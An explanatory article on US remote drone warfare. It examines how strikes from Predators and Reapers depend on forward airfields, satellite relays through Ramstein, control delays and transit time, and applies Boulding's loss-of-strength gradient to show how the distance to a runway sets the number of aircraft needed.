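# Remote drone warfare and its dependence on forward bases and ground intelligence

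## How a remote strike is put together, and why distance weakens armed force

Remote drone warfare is attack by aircraft that carry no people and whose pilots sit far outside the country where the weapons land. The United States has practised it since 2001, in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere. Its two main aircraft have been the Predator (MQ-1), a slow propeller plane, and the larger Reaper (MQ-9), which succeeded it. A pilot and a camera operator control the aircraft through a satellite link, often from a base in Nevada. The practice continues with less publicity than it once had. Washington has not confirmed a strike on al-Qaeda in Yemen since 2020, but Yemeni media and analysts reported several during 2025 and into 2026, according to Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*

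### One strike on the map

On 3 November 2002, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) Predator drone fired a missile at a car in the desert of Marib province, Yemen, killing six men. One was Abu Ali al-Harithi, a senior al-Qaeda figure whom the United States suspected of planning the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. It was the first American targeted killing by drone away from a conventional battlefield.

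A joint American and Yemeni team on the ground in Yemen had been tracing Harithi's telephone calls for weeks, according to Wikipedia. Airwars' *Yemen*, a record of reported American actions there, relates that he then used a mobile phone that US intelligence had linked to him, and that a listening device on a truck in Kuwait reportedly picked up the call. The Christian Science Monitor's *The intrigue behind the drone strike* reported that month that the Predators watching the Yemeni interior operated from nearby Djibouti. The crew's location is less certain, but the director of GlobalSecurity.org, a think tank in Washington, told The Independent that officers at CIA headquarters had very likely flown the aircraft and fired the missile. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, deputy head of the US military command for the Middle East, gave the final go-ahead from Tampa, Florida, where he watched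 the video on a wall screen. Airwars recounts from a later interview that he told the CIA's director by telephone that he would make the decision.

| Part of the attack | Place | Straight-line distance from the car |
|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead to fire | Tampa, Florida | about 12,600 km |
| Crew (probable) | CIA headquarters, Virginia | about 11,500 km |
| Interception of the call | Kuwait | about 1,550 km |
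| Runway | Djibouti | about 520 km |
| Tracing of earlier calls | Yemen | within the country |

Signals for later strikes in Yemen also passed through Europe. In *Court rejects German responsibility in Yemen drone case*, Jones (2025) reported on a 2012 attack in which signals passed through the American air base at Ramstein. A case over the attack ended in Germany's Constitutional Court in July 2025.

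The airfield in Djibouti was a forward base, which is an airfield or other site near the area of operations, usually on another state's territory. The intercepted call was signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications, mainly mobile phones. Human intelligence is information from people, such as paid informants, agents and prisoners. The joint team could work in Yemen only because the government there allowed it. Permission to use a state's bases, airspace or territory, or to strike on its soil, is called host-nation consent. Aircraft have to return to base for fuel, so watching one area day and night takes several aircraft in turn. This continuous coverage is called an orbit, which the Air Force also calls a combat line.

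In the November 2002 strike, the people who decided and fired were more than 11,000 kilometres from the car, but the runway and the tracing team were closer. This raises the question of which parts of an attack can be done by remote control and which must still be done near the target.

### Boulding's gradient

Kenneth Boulding, an economist and peace activist, set out the standard account of how distance weakens armed force in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), forty years before the Marib strike. He used the term "loss-of-strength gradient" for the rate at which usable military strength falls with distance from home, and summarised the principle as "the further, the weaker". *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes this phrase along with Boulding's diagrams. Strength falls because moving violence takes resources, just as moving goods does (Boulding, 1965, *The Meaning of the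 Twentieth Century*). An army far from home is harder to feed and organise. When the German armies drove into Russia in the Second World War, their supply lines grew longer and they weakened, while the Russian lines grew shorter.

In its simplest form the gradient is a straight line:

S(x) = H − c·x

Here S(x) is the strength a country can use at a distance of x kilometres, H is its strength at home, and c is the strength it loses per kilometre. On a graph with distance along the bottom and strength up the side, the line starts at height H and slopes down to the right. Now put a rival at distance D, with home strength K and the same rate of loss, so that its line slopes down to the left. The two lines cross at

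x = D/2 + (H − K)/(2c)

The first country is stronger up to that point, and the rival is stronger beyond it. A weak state can therefore be safe at home from a much stronger one if it is far enough away. But if H − c·D is greater than K, the lines never meet between the two capitals, and the first country is stronger even on the rival's own ground. Boulding described such a rival as not unconditionally viable.

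A forward base reduces the strength a country loses to distance by letting its forces start closer to the target. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a country has 100 units of strength and loses one unit every 100 kilometres. It can use 20 units against a target 8,000 kilometres away. If it moves 60 units in peacetime to a base 7,500 kilometres out, the graph has a second peak of 60 units at the base. Strength falls at the same rate over the remaining 500 kilometres, so 55 units reach the target. The country would need 135 units at home to deliver 55 without the base. Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, read Boulding as making this argument about the Cold War: placing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way to raise American strength against the Soviet Union than adding to the American total. The base does not change c, the rate at which strength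 falls with distance. The country has moved its forces most of the way in advance, and it now depends on whoever owns the land under the base.

The arithmetic is simpler than the reality it describes, and nobody has a good unit for strength, H. Boulding thought in 1962 that strength could be measured, though with difficulty, but Pickering notes that by 1989 he had decided it was virtually impossible.

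Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, objected early on to the straight line, arguing that the long haul seldom limits a distant army. In Wohlstetter (1968), in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, the bottlenecks lie inside the theatre of war, in its harbours, roads, railways and terrain. He cited studies in which the United States could supply a force on the border of Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away with four times the tonnage that China could deliver from 450 miles. Had the Korean War been 2,000 miles further off, supporting American forces there would have cost less than three-tenths of one per cent more per year. Part of the disagreement disappears if distance is measured in cost instead of miles, a substitution that Schelling (1963), in *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, had already pointed out in a review of Boulding's book. Shipping by sea is cheap, so Thailand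 is closer to California in terms of transport costs than the mileage suggests. The rest of Wohlstetter's objection still matters for drones, because it places the difficulty in the last few hundred kilometres. He also expected communications satellites to allow "a much more detailed and centralized control of classical wars in distant theaters", which fairly describes the scene in Tampa 34 years later.

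In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter still saw a use for bases in a war of repeated conventional bombing, where he found enormous differences in cost between delivering explosives from far off and from close in. A country can afford a very long flight to drop one bomb, but if it wants to keep an aircraft over the same valley every day for years, it has to pay for that flight every day.

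### Whether technology flattened the line

Boulding himself thought the gradient was becoming less important. The range of a deadly projectile had been a few yards in the age of the spear, a few miles at the start of the twentieth century and a few hundred miles by the Second World War. By the 1960s it was approaching 12,500 miles, half the circumference of the earth, beyond which more range is useless. Armies had also become cheaper to move. He concluded that every place was now within reach and that no state, however large, could count on being safe at home.

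In 2007 Kieran Webb disputed the idea that proximity no longer counted. By then the idea had reached President George W. Bush, and supporters of bringing American forces home were using it as an argument. Webb held that distance still matters because war is competitive and great-power status does not last. Faster transport helps a country only to the extent that its enemy has not gained as much, and a lead in ships and aircraft lasts only as long as the wealth behind it. His evidence came largely from supply. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, ships still carried about 85 per cent of the dry cargo that went to the theatre, and aircraft about 15 per cent. Forward bases are much of the reason American strength seems to fall so little with distance. On Webb's account, the United States could not withdraw its forward forces and expect to keep the same reach permanently.

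Boulding can be right about missiles and Webb about cargo ships, because the two cases differ. A ballistic missile makes one trip and carries everything it needs to destroy its target, while an army needs food every day it stays. An armed drone is much more like the army, because it flies out, waits for hours over a road or a house, returns for fuel and repair, and goes out again. The radio signal that steers it crosses an ocean with little difficulty, but the aircraft has to cover every kilometre at the speed of a propeller plane.

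Distance does more than make supply harder. In 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke, political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, argue that voters also care less about a remote war, and that intelligence about a remote place is harder to collect and understand. Their evidence is that the United States has tended to do badly when it fights far from home. That record cannot separate the effects of supply, interest and information, since Americans usually both care less about a distant war and understand it less well. Pickering tested ten measures of distance between states against the wars of 1946 to 2001 and found that distance remained an important variable, but his finding concerns which states go to war rather than how well they fight.

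Boulding also saw the information problem, writing that the longer a projectile's range, the harder it is to aim and to know whether it has hit its target. Schelling doubted that distance alone mattered much. He cited the battle of the Marne in 1914, when German headquarters lost touch with its armies and a lieutenant colonel it had sent to the front gave the order to retreat. A drone's camera removes much of the difficulty Boulding described, because the crew watches the missile land. It is harder to tell from the air whether the people below are who the crew believes they are, and the first months of armed drone flights provided an example.

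### From Bosnia to the Reaper

The Predator began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. It first flew over Bosnia in 1995, and the units that operated it, including the pilots, travelled to the region with it. *What lies over the horizon?* (Archambault, 2025) recounts its first armed use on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan, when a Predator targeted the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and missed. In November, a drone missile killed Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's third-ranking leader. In spring 2002, a Predator fired at three men in the Afghan mountains, one of whom appeared to be Osama bin Laden. According to RANE's *Predator Drones in the War on Terrorism* (2005), examination of the bodies showed that he was not among them.

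In May 2002 General Hal Hornburg, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, approved remote split operations, which made the system fully remote. A local crew launches and lands the drone, and a distant crew flies the mission by satellite. The CIA may already have worked in a similar way, since The Independent's expert mentioned reports that crews at CIA headquarters had flown drones over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War From Afar* (2003) describes how the Air Force's version worked in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airmen at the forward base took the Predator up to about 1,000 feet, where a pilot in the United States took over. At least once, a pilot in the United States fired a missile at a target in Iraq.

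The saving in people was modest. One Predator deployment usually needed 60 troops, and about two dozen of them could now stay at home. The mechanics still had to go, as did the launch and recovery crew, who get the aircraft into the air and back on the ground. With four Predators in the theatre, the American presence shrank by only about 100. Officers valued the flexibility more, because a crew at home could switch from one war to another with almost no notice, while the ground crews had to pack up and move. In Boulding's terms, c had fallen close to zero for the pilots but had hardly changed for the mechanics.

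Image analysis moved out of the theatre more completely than flying did. During the Iraq war, a station of 27 trailers at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia processed pictures and video from Predators and other aircraft. Moving its equipment to the Gulf would have filled 17 of the Air Force's largest transport planes, and its 600 specialists would have had to move too. The general in charge of intelligence at Air Combat Command saw no reason to station them there. But the main air operations centre, where planners decided what the aircraft would do, was still in Saudi Arabia.

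From the late 2000s, the Reaper was the main armed drone. By then the United States had two overlapping drone programmes. The military's programme served commanders in the open wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A secretive part of it, under the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs raids and manhunts, worked in Yemen and Somalia. The CIA ran a covert programme, mainly in Pakistan. The division matters for secrecy and for who answers to whom, but the two programmes were never fully separate. In the Marib strike, the aircraft belonged to the CIA, a general gave the go-ahead, and a signals team from the special operations command helped with the search.

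Both programmes needed runways. *A Visual Glossary*, The Intercept's guide to the terms in a leaked Pentagon study, notes that drones "have to take off from somewhere". In 2012 the special operations command was flying 11 Predators and five Reapers over Yemen and the Horn of Africa, and it had bases for them in Djibouti, Kenya and Ethiopia.

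## The control link from the United States to the aircraft

A pilot in Nevada and a Reaper over Yemen are almost 14,000 kilometres apart. The pilot's commands and the pictures from the drone's camera travel through undersea cable, a ground station in Europe and a satellite. The delay is long enough that, for most of the history of armed drones, crews in Nevada did not land their own aircraft.

### The route of one command

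When a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada moves the stick to the left, the ground control station, which serves as the drone's cockpit, turns the movement into data. Fibre-optic cables carry the data across the United States and under the Atlantic to Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. An antenna there sends it to a satellite, which retransmits it to the drone, and the drone banks left. Video returns by the same route, and Ramstein passes it on to intelligence sites as well as to the crew.

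Much of this is known from top-secret slides dated July 2012, which The Intercept obtained from a source and reported in *Germany is the Tell-Tale Heart of America’s Drone War* (2015). A German appeal court later came to the same view in a 2019 judgment, reproduced in Rešlová's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. The court found every indication that the control data passed through Ramstein in real time, as a necessary link between pilots and drones.

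The drone carries two radios, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, an investigation of the companies behind the drone programme. The launch and recovery crew uses a C-band radio, which reaches about 170 miles (270 kilometres) from the airfield. The distant crew uses a radio in the higher-frequency Ku-band, which works through the satellite.

Video takes up far more of the satellite link than commands do. The second generation of the drones' main camera needed 3 to 10 megabits per second. According to CorpWatch, an analyst needed video at 45 megabits per second to tell whether someone was holding an object the size of an AK-47 rifle. On those figures, the ordinary picture was too coarse to show whether someone was holding a rifle.

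The military did not have enough satellites of its own to carry all this video. Baghal noted in a paper for the Air Force's staff college that Predators and Reapers sent it entirely through commercial satellites, which were not guaranteed to be available and whose positions the Pentagon could request but not dictate. In early 2009, as President Obama was expanding the drone war to Yemen and Somalia, the military found a gap in its satellite coverage. After an urgent call from the Pentagon, the company Intelsat moved its Galaxy-26 satellite from above the United States to above the Indian Ocean.

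### Why the signal goes through Germany

Radio waves of this kind travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. For an aircraft at height h, the horizon lies at a distance of roughly

d = √(2Rh)

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,370 kilometres. An aircraft 5 kilometres up therefore drops out of an antenna's view after about 250 kilometres, which is close to CorpWatch's limit for the C-band radio. The plaintiffs in the German court case over Ramstein made the same point, as Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, records: the curvature of the Earth rules out direct control from the United States.

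A satellite can relay signals past the curve of the Earth, but a single geostationary satellite cannot link Creech to Marib in Yemen. Geostationary satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circling once a day so that they stay over the same spot. Each covers a little less than half the globe. A satellite in view of Creech can be at most about 79 degrees of longitude away, and for Marib the limit is about 81 degrees. The two places are 161 degrees apart, slightly more than the two limits added together, so no geostationary satellite is in view of both. In practice the shortfall is larger, because an antenna works badly when it points at the horizon. Afghanistan is even farther from Creech in longitude, so one satellite is not enough there either.

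The signal therefore has to either come down to a ground station between Nevada and the target and go up again to a second satellite, or travel the first part of the way by cable. Cable is faster. According to The Intercept, the delay from additional satellite relays would have made swift manoeuvres impossible. Ramstein is far enough east to reach a satellite over the Indian Ocean, and it is a secure American base with room for the equipment. The relay centre there, finished in late 2013, has six large antennas under white domes.

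When the Air Force asked Congress for the money in 2010, it wrote that without Ramstein, drone "weapon strikes cannot be supported". An agency requesting money is likely to stress the need for it. Brandon Bryant, a former drone camera operator who became a critic of the programme, told The Intercept that the United States could instead find another base in the region with a view of the same satellites, or send crews much closer to their targets. By his account, the system needed a ground station in the region, but not necessarily in Germany.

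The station also needed staff. Bryant told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in an interview that Airwars has archived, that crews called Ramstein before and after every mission and whenever the signal was weak. The people there handled the video feeds and assigned the codes each crew used to connect to the relay.

The transatlantic cable became part of the system because of a legal problem. In 2000, pilots at Ramstein steered unarmed Predators, launched from Uzbekistan, over a compound near Kandahar where the CIA suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Richard Whittle, who wrote a history of the Predator, told The Intercept that when the agency wanted to arm the aircraft, a Defense Department lawyer objected that nobody could fire from German soil without asking the German government. The CIA considered putting the cockpit on a ship or elsewhere in Europe, but decided to put the pilots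 at its headquarters in Virginia and connect them by cable to the antenna in Germany. This arrangement was the origin of the remote split operations that the Air Force approved in 2002.

Once a cable connects the cockpit to the antenna, it hardly matters where the cockpit is. *GA-ASI Opens Remote Split Operation Facility to Remotely Fly MQ-9s for AFRICOM* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, opened a control site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 30 October 2026. The company leases six Reapers to the US military command for Africa and supplies the crews. It is moving the pilots from Africa to North Dakota. John Hoeven, a senator from the state, expects the move to save more than $10 million a year. The aircraft still need an airfield within reach of the places they watch.

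### The delay, and why local crews handled landing

The distances set a minimum delay, because radio waves travel through space at about 300,000 kilometres per second and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000.

| Leg of the trip | Distance | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada to Ramstein by cable | about 9,000 km | 0.05 seconds |
| Ramstein to the satellite | about 36,000 km | 0.12 seconds |
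| Satellite to the drone | about 36,000 km | 0.12 seconds |
| Total, one way | about 81,000 km | 0.29 seconds |

Commands reach the drone through a geostationary satellite and the video returns the same way, so nearly 0.6 seconds pass between the pilot moving the stick and seeing the drone respond. Better electronics cannot shorten this delay as long as the signal takes that route.

Crews and researchers report longer delays. David Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel who studies remote flying, gives a range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way (*Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*). CorpWatch puts the trip from the United States to a drone over Yemen at about one second. A Popular Mechanics article from Creech, reprinted by SatNews (2009), mentions a two-second delay. The highest figure, six seconds, comes from Major Craig Babbitt, who commanded a launch squadron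 in Southwest Asia in the Predator years (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *A Division of Labor*). Some of these figures may be for one direction and others for the round trip, and equipment differed from year to year. Compressing, encrypting and routing the data probably account for much of the delay beyond the minimum.

Even the shorter delays make manual landing hard. An aircraft that touches down at 100 knots covers about 100 metres in two seconds. If a gust lifts one wing, the pilot sees it late, corrects, sees no effect, and corrects again. When both corrections arrive, the aircraft rolls too far the other way. The Predator was especially vulnerable to gusts. A launch pilot interviewed in McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator* described it as a light aircraft, sensitive to crosswinds and hard to land smoothly.

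Thirtyacre measured the effect of delay on 29 fighter pilots, who flew 348 simulated dogfights with up to 1.25 seconds between moving the controls and seeing the result. He scored their final positions from −1, directly in front of the enemy, to 1, directly behind. With short delays, the pilots rolled past the angle they wanted or stopped before it. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also lost control of their speed, because the throttle lagged too. A delay of 1.25 seconds reduced the average score by 0.406 in the high-speed fights, enough to turn an even fight into a probable defeat. A dogfight is much faster than a Reaper's approach to a runway, so the size of the effect does not apply to landings, but a pilot landing by satellite would be prone to the same overshooting.

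The launch and recovery crew had to stay at the forward base, where their radio could reach the aircraft directly, with almost no delay. Babbitt's pilots controlled the Predator only within 25 miles of the base.

The delay mattered less between take-off and landing, because the autopilot held the altitude, speed and circling pattern that the crew set. Moving targets were still hard to hit. Mark Mazzetti of The New York Times wrote in 2012, in a passage quoted by Hot Air's *Wait, you guys practice tracking enemies by using civilian cars?* (2012), that the picture on a pilot's screen had for years been seconds behind events. Senior al-Qaeda members in Yemen had told a local reporter that they moved around as much as possible when they heard a drone. Military officials said they had reduced the problem of delay but would not explain how.

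Satellites in lower orbits are one way to reduce the signal delay. In December 2022 General Atomics and the Air National Guard flew a Reaper that used them for its control link, and early tests showed a much shorter delay, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023). A signal takes less than a hundredth of a second to travel up to a satellite at 1,000 kilometres and back down. A large network of such satellites also covers the poles, which geostationary satellites cannot reach. If the satellites can pass data to one another, the signal may not need a ground station in the target's part of the world.

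### When the link breaks

Crews call a break in the radio or satellite connection to a drone "lost link". The pilot prepares for it by entering an emergency route into the aircraft. A Predator or Reaper that loses its satellite connection flies to a set point and circles there. If the connection does not come back after a while, the drone returns to its base and circles nearby until the launch and recovery crew can take control with the line-of-sight radio. A Reaper without a link can get home, but nobody can look through its camera or fire its missiles.

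The procedure does not always work. On 21 August 2017 a crew at Creech lost contact with a Predator flying normally at 13,000 feet somewhere in the Middle East or Central Asia. They were still working through the problem when radar controllers told them that the aircraft had crashed. Investigators found no evidence that it had tried to fly its emergency route, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The most likely cause was the failure of a module in the flight controls, which mechanics had replaced six days earlier. That failure would have both broken the link and stopped the aircraft from flying.

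Two weeks later, another Creech crew lost the link to a Predator 16 hours into its mission, within a minute of starting their shift. Radar controllers and a fighter aircraft searched along the emergency route but did not find the Predator. In a report to the U.S. Air Force a year later, the same investigator could not explain why the link broke, and nobody had found the wreckage.

The local radio link can fail too. In May 2017, a launch and recovery crew in the Middle East lost the signal to a Reaper as it was coming in to land, and the aircraft crashed, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018).

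The United States has more recently lost Reapers in its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Enemy fire accounts for many of those losses, but an anonymous official told reporters in August that an unspecified number had crashed after the communications link failed, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*. The official gave no cause for the failures. Jamming could have caused them, as could damage to a ground station or a fault on board like the one in August 2017. By this account, link failure destroyed aircraft in a war against a state, as well as in the less contested airspace where the United States had flown most of its drones.

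An enemy can also intercept video from a drone without disrupting the link. In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that fighters in Iraq had recorded live video from Predators with commercial software that cost about $26. They could do this because the military had not encrypted the video. American forces found recordings on captured laptops, but there was no evidence that the fighters could steer a drone or interfere with its flight. The video could still show them which places the Americans were watching.

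### Taking off and landing by satellite

The Air Force has since found a way to land a Reaper from another continent despite the delay. An autopilot on the aircraft makes the quick corrections during take-off and landing, so they no longer have to be sent over the satellite link. The distant crew supervises and can intervene. The Air Force calls this combination of autopilot and satellite control "satellite launch and recovery".

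Mechanics at the airfield start the engine with a portable control unit, then hand the aircraft over to the distant crew. The crew taxis it to the runway over a satellite link, and the autopilot handles the takeoff. According to Munguia, in *SLR*, the portable unit replaces the local cockpit and its ground antenna, and local pilots are no longer needed.

General Atomics demonstrated take-off and landing by satellite link in December 2017 with the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper that it had designed for automatic landing. A crew in California taxied the aircraft at an airfield in Arizona, about 300 miles away, and made six automatic take-offs and landings, according to AIN's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery* (2018). The Reapers then in service needed a pilot to land them by hand. An Air Force test squadron proved the method on a Reaper in 2021, and airmen moved one from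 Hawaii to Guam and then to Palau in an exercise the next year.

On 10 December 2022, a Reaper flown by an Air Force squadron in Florida landed at night at an undisclosed air base in Southwest Asia. Refuelling specialists who had arrived on a transport plane filled the Reaper's tanks from that plane, and other airmen prepared it for flight. The crew in Florida then launched it again by satellite to continue its mission. The Air Force described this as the first such refuelling stop in a combat area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

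The reported reductions in staff and equipment are large. A deployment that used to take about 55 maintainers, plus control stations and antennas, can now take 10 people and a pallet and a half of equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. In a test at a Polish drone base, eight people did work that previously required between 30 and 150 (Gocso, in *USAFE-AFAFRICA demonstrates breakthrough mobile MQ-9A satellite launch, recovery package*).

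Both figures come from short trials at well-equipped airfields. The team of 10 went to an Air Force base in North Dakota for an exercise of less than two weeks with two Reapers, and it borrowed towing tractors and other ground equipment from the base. A unit that keeps an orbit going for months would need more mechanics and spare parts, and it could not count on finding tractors at a remote airstrip.

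An airfield without a local cockpit and antenna also lacks a backup for the satellite link. Under the older arrangement, a drone that lost its satellite connection could fly home and wait for the local crew to take over by radio. Without that option, the drone depends more on the satellite link when it most needs a pilot.

The Air Force plans eventually to stop landing Reapers by hand, and satellite-controlled landings are becoming standard practice, according to the National Guard. This change removes the last pilots from the forward base, but the Reaper still needs a runway, fuel and missiles there, as well as people to load the weapons and repair the aircraft between flights.

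## Regional airfields and the price of transit

A Reaper can fly for most of a day, so its runway does not have to be next to the target. But flying out and back reduces the time it can spend watching, and another aircraft has to fill the gap. The distance to the runway therefore determines how many aircraft, mechanics and crews it takes to keep up an orbit.

### The arithmetic of one orbit

Suppose a drone can stay in the air for E hours, flies at v kilometres per hour and has to watch a place d kilometres from its airfield. The flight out takes d/v hours, and so does the flight back. The hours left over are its time on station, T:

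T = E − 2d/v

Covering all 24 hours takes this many launches a day:

N = 24/T = 24/(E − 2d/v)

An endurance of E = 20 hours and a speed of v = 300 km/h are round, cautious assumptions for a Reaper. An Air Force caption printed by Task & Purpose gives 20 hours of continuous flight, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists an endurance of 27 hours. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists a cruise speed of about 230 miles per hour, or 370 km/h. A drone that carries missiles and keeps some fuel in reserve will probably not reach its maximum endurance, and a crew may fly more slowly to save fuel.

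| Distance to target | Flight out and back | Time on station | Launches a day | Average number of drones in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 1.0 hours | 19.0 hours | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 471 km | 3.1 hours | 16.9 hours | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,065 km | 7.1 hours | 12.9 hours | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2,400 km | 16.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The shortest distance is typical of the war in Iraq. The next two are averages for Yemen and Somalia, and 2,400 kilometres is roughly the flight distance from Qatar to Kabul.

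Time on station falls in a straight line with distance, as strength does in Boulding's model. Home strength, H, is the 20 hours the drone can fly, and it loses one hour for every 150 kilometres to the target. The number of launches needed to maintain an orbit rises increasingly steeply with distance. Keeping one drone overhead at all times takes 1.2 launches a day for a target beside the runway, 2.4 at 1,500 kilometres, 4.8 at 2,250 and 9.6 at 2,625. At 3,000 kilometres, which is vE/2, the drone arrives with just enough fuel to return, so continuous coverage is impossible however many are launched.

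A forward base is much more useful in some places than in others. Moving the runway from 2,400 kilometres away to 1,065 reduces the number of launches needed by about four a day, while moving it from 1,065 kilometres to 150 reduces it by about four a week.

### Flights over Yemen and Somalia

The most detailed public measurements of this effect come from *Small Footprint Operations 5/13*, a secret Pentagon study that a source leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. The Pentagon's intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance task force produced the study in May 2013, with analysis by IBM. The team interviewed members of Task Force 48-4, the special operations unit that hunted al-Qaeda and its allies in the region, and collected data on the unit's operations from January 2011 to June 2012.

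The military had an interest in the study's result. According to The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, the Obama administration was publicly considering moving most of its drone programme from the CIA to the Pentagon, and the military was eager to argue for more bases, more drones and better sensors. Anyone can check the study's distances on a map, but its claim that there were too few orbits is harder to judge because it rests on the military's own view of how many it needed.

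In Iraq, 80 per cent of targets were within 150 kilometres of a base, and in Afghanistan 80 per cent were within 400 kilometres. The places the unit wanted to watch in Yemen were on average 471 kilometres from the airfield in Djibouti, and those in Somalia were on average 1,065 kilometres from it. Some journeys to Somalia were shorter than this figure suggests, since the unit also had airfields in Ethiopia and Kenya.

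Aircraft spent about half their flight time in transit and produced 38 per cent fewer orbits per flight than in other theatres. These figures are consistent if flights in the other theatres lasted equally long and spent about a fifth of their time in transit.

Half is far more transit time than in the worked example, where a Reaper with 20 hours of endurance would spend about 16 per cent of its flight travelling to and from Yemen, or 36 per cent to and from Somalia. The difference is largely because most of the unit's drones were Predators, which cruise at about 84 miles per hour (135 km/h), according to the U.S. Air Force. At that speed, the average round trip to Yemen takes seven hours instead of three, and the round trip to Somalia takes almost 16.

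The unit also depended on crewed spy planes, especially the U-28, a small propeller aircraft. Crewed planes made most of the flights over Yemen as of June 2012, according to a chart in the study reported by The Intercept. These planes have to land when they run short of fuel or their pilots' working day ends. A hypothetical plane that flies for six hours at 400 km/h would spend nearly 40 per cent of its flight getting to Yemen and back.

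Three orbits over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day, or five per orbit, compared with 1.4 per orbit for the Reaper in the worked example. If the five aircraft had taken turns, each would have spent less than five hours on station. Some were over the same target at the same time, so each probably stayed longer than that.

Even so, the unit averaged only 2.9 orbits over Yemen, spread across three or more operating areas, and 0.8 over Somalia. Before a strike, commanders gathered several aircraft over one target, which left other suspects unwatched. The analysts called these gaps "blinks", and after each one the unit had to start looking for the suspect again.

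The study gives only modest support to the idea that distance was the main problem, though more drones would have closed some of the gaps. A lack of constant surveillance contributed to about 10 per cent of the failures to find and locate a target, and the analysts blamed delays mainly on poor intelligence, according to The Intercept's copy of the slides.

### From the Gulf to Afghanistan

In August 2021 the United States gave up its last airfield in Afghanistan. That October it began Operation Enduring Sentinel, a mission to carry out strikes and surveillance there without forces on the ground, known as over-the-horizon operations. The mission was still running in August 2026, according to the Lead Inspector General (2026), who oversees it for Congress.

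The nearest base was Al Udeid in Qatar, about 2,000 kilometres from Kabul in a straight line, but that line crosses Iran. The route around Iran, over the Gulf of Oman and north through western Pakistan, is about 2,350 kilometres. On the assumptions of the worked example, a Reaper would spend 15.7 hours in transit and 4.3 hours over Kabul, and sustaining an orbit would take 5.5 launches a day.

At his Senate confirmation hearing in February 2022 to lead CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East and Central Asia, General Michael Kurilla said that transit took up about two-thirds of flight time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In March 2023, as the head of the command, he told the Senate that the share was 80 per cent, according to a transcript from CENTCOM (2023). For a 20-hour flight to Kabul and back, the formula gives 64 per cent at the Reaper's published cruise speed and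 78 per cent at 300 km/h, so both figures are plausible. Kurilla did not explain the difference, and he may have been counting other aircraft as well.

Analysts disagreed in autumn 2021 over whether the arrangement could work. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directed defence research at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Over-the-Horizon Does Not Have to Mean Next Door* (2021) that it could. She wrote that drones from the Gulf could stay over Afghanistan for more than 10 hours without refuelling. They suited long, dull flights because they had no pilots on board to tire. The Air Force did not expect to use them in a war against a major power, so the flights would not wear out aircraft it needed more. A base in Central Asia would be more efficient, but Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan had charged a great deal for bases in the past and had proved unreliable hosts.

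John Venable, a retired Air Force officer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated similar flying times but was more pessimistic. In *U.S. Over-the-Horizon Capability for Afghanistan*, Venable (2021) put the flight from Qatar at five hours to central Afghanistan and six to the north, with at least eight hours left over the target. He called American capabilities "very limited" because Pakistan could close its airspace at any time, cloud often blocked the Reaper's cameras, and a target could move before a weapon arrived. Fighters from the Gulf would take about two and a half to three hours to arrive, and cruise missiles an hour to an hour and a half.

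Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Paul Lushenko, an Army officer, raised the sharpest doubts in Brookings' *US faces immense obstacles to continued drone war in Afghanistan*. They wrote that drones from Qatar would burn so much fuel on the way that they might need a closer place to land, and that without one it was unclear how the United States could carry out strikes at all. They warned that less time over the target would also mean less intelligence and more mistakes, and cited the American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. But by their own account, drones had watched the suspect for eight hours that day, so a short time over the target does not explain the error.

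The estimates imply very different workloads:

| Estimate | Time on station | Launches a day for one orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Pettyjohn | more than 10 hours | fewer than 2.4 |
| Venable | at least 8 hours | 3 or fewer |
| Kurilla in 2022 (two-thirds of a 20-hour flight in transit) | 6.7 hours | 3.6 |
| Kurilla in 2023 (80 per cent of a 20-hour flight in transit) | 4 hours | 6 |

Defense Daily reported in 2023 that Reapers had flown to Afghanistan from allied bases on the Arabian Peninsula. The drones could therefore manage without a closer place to land. The flights also show that a standard Reaper can fly farther than the range of 1,150 miles (1,850 km) published in the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, since the journey to Kabul and back is more than twice that distance.

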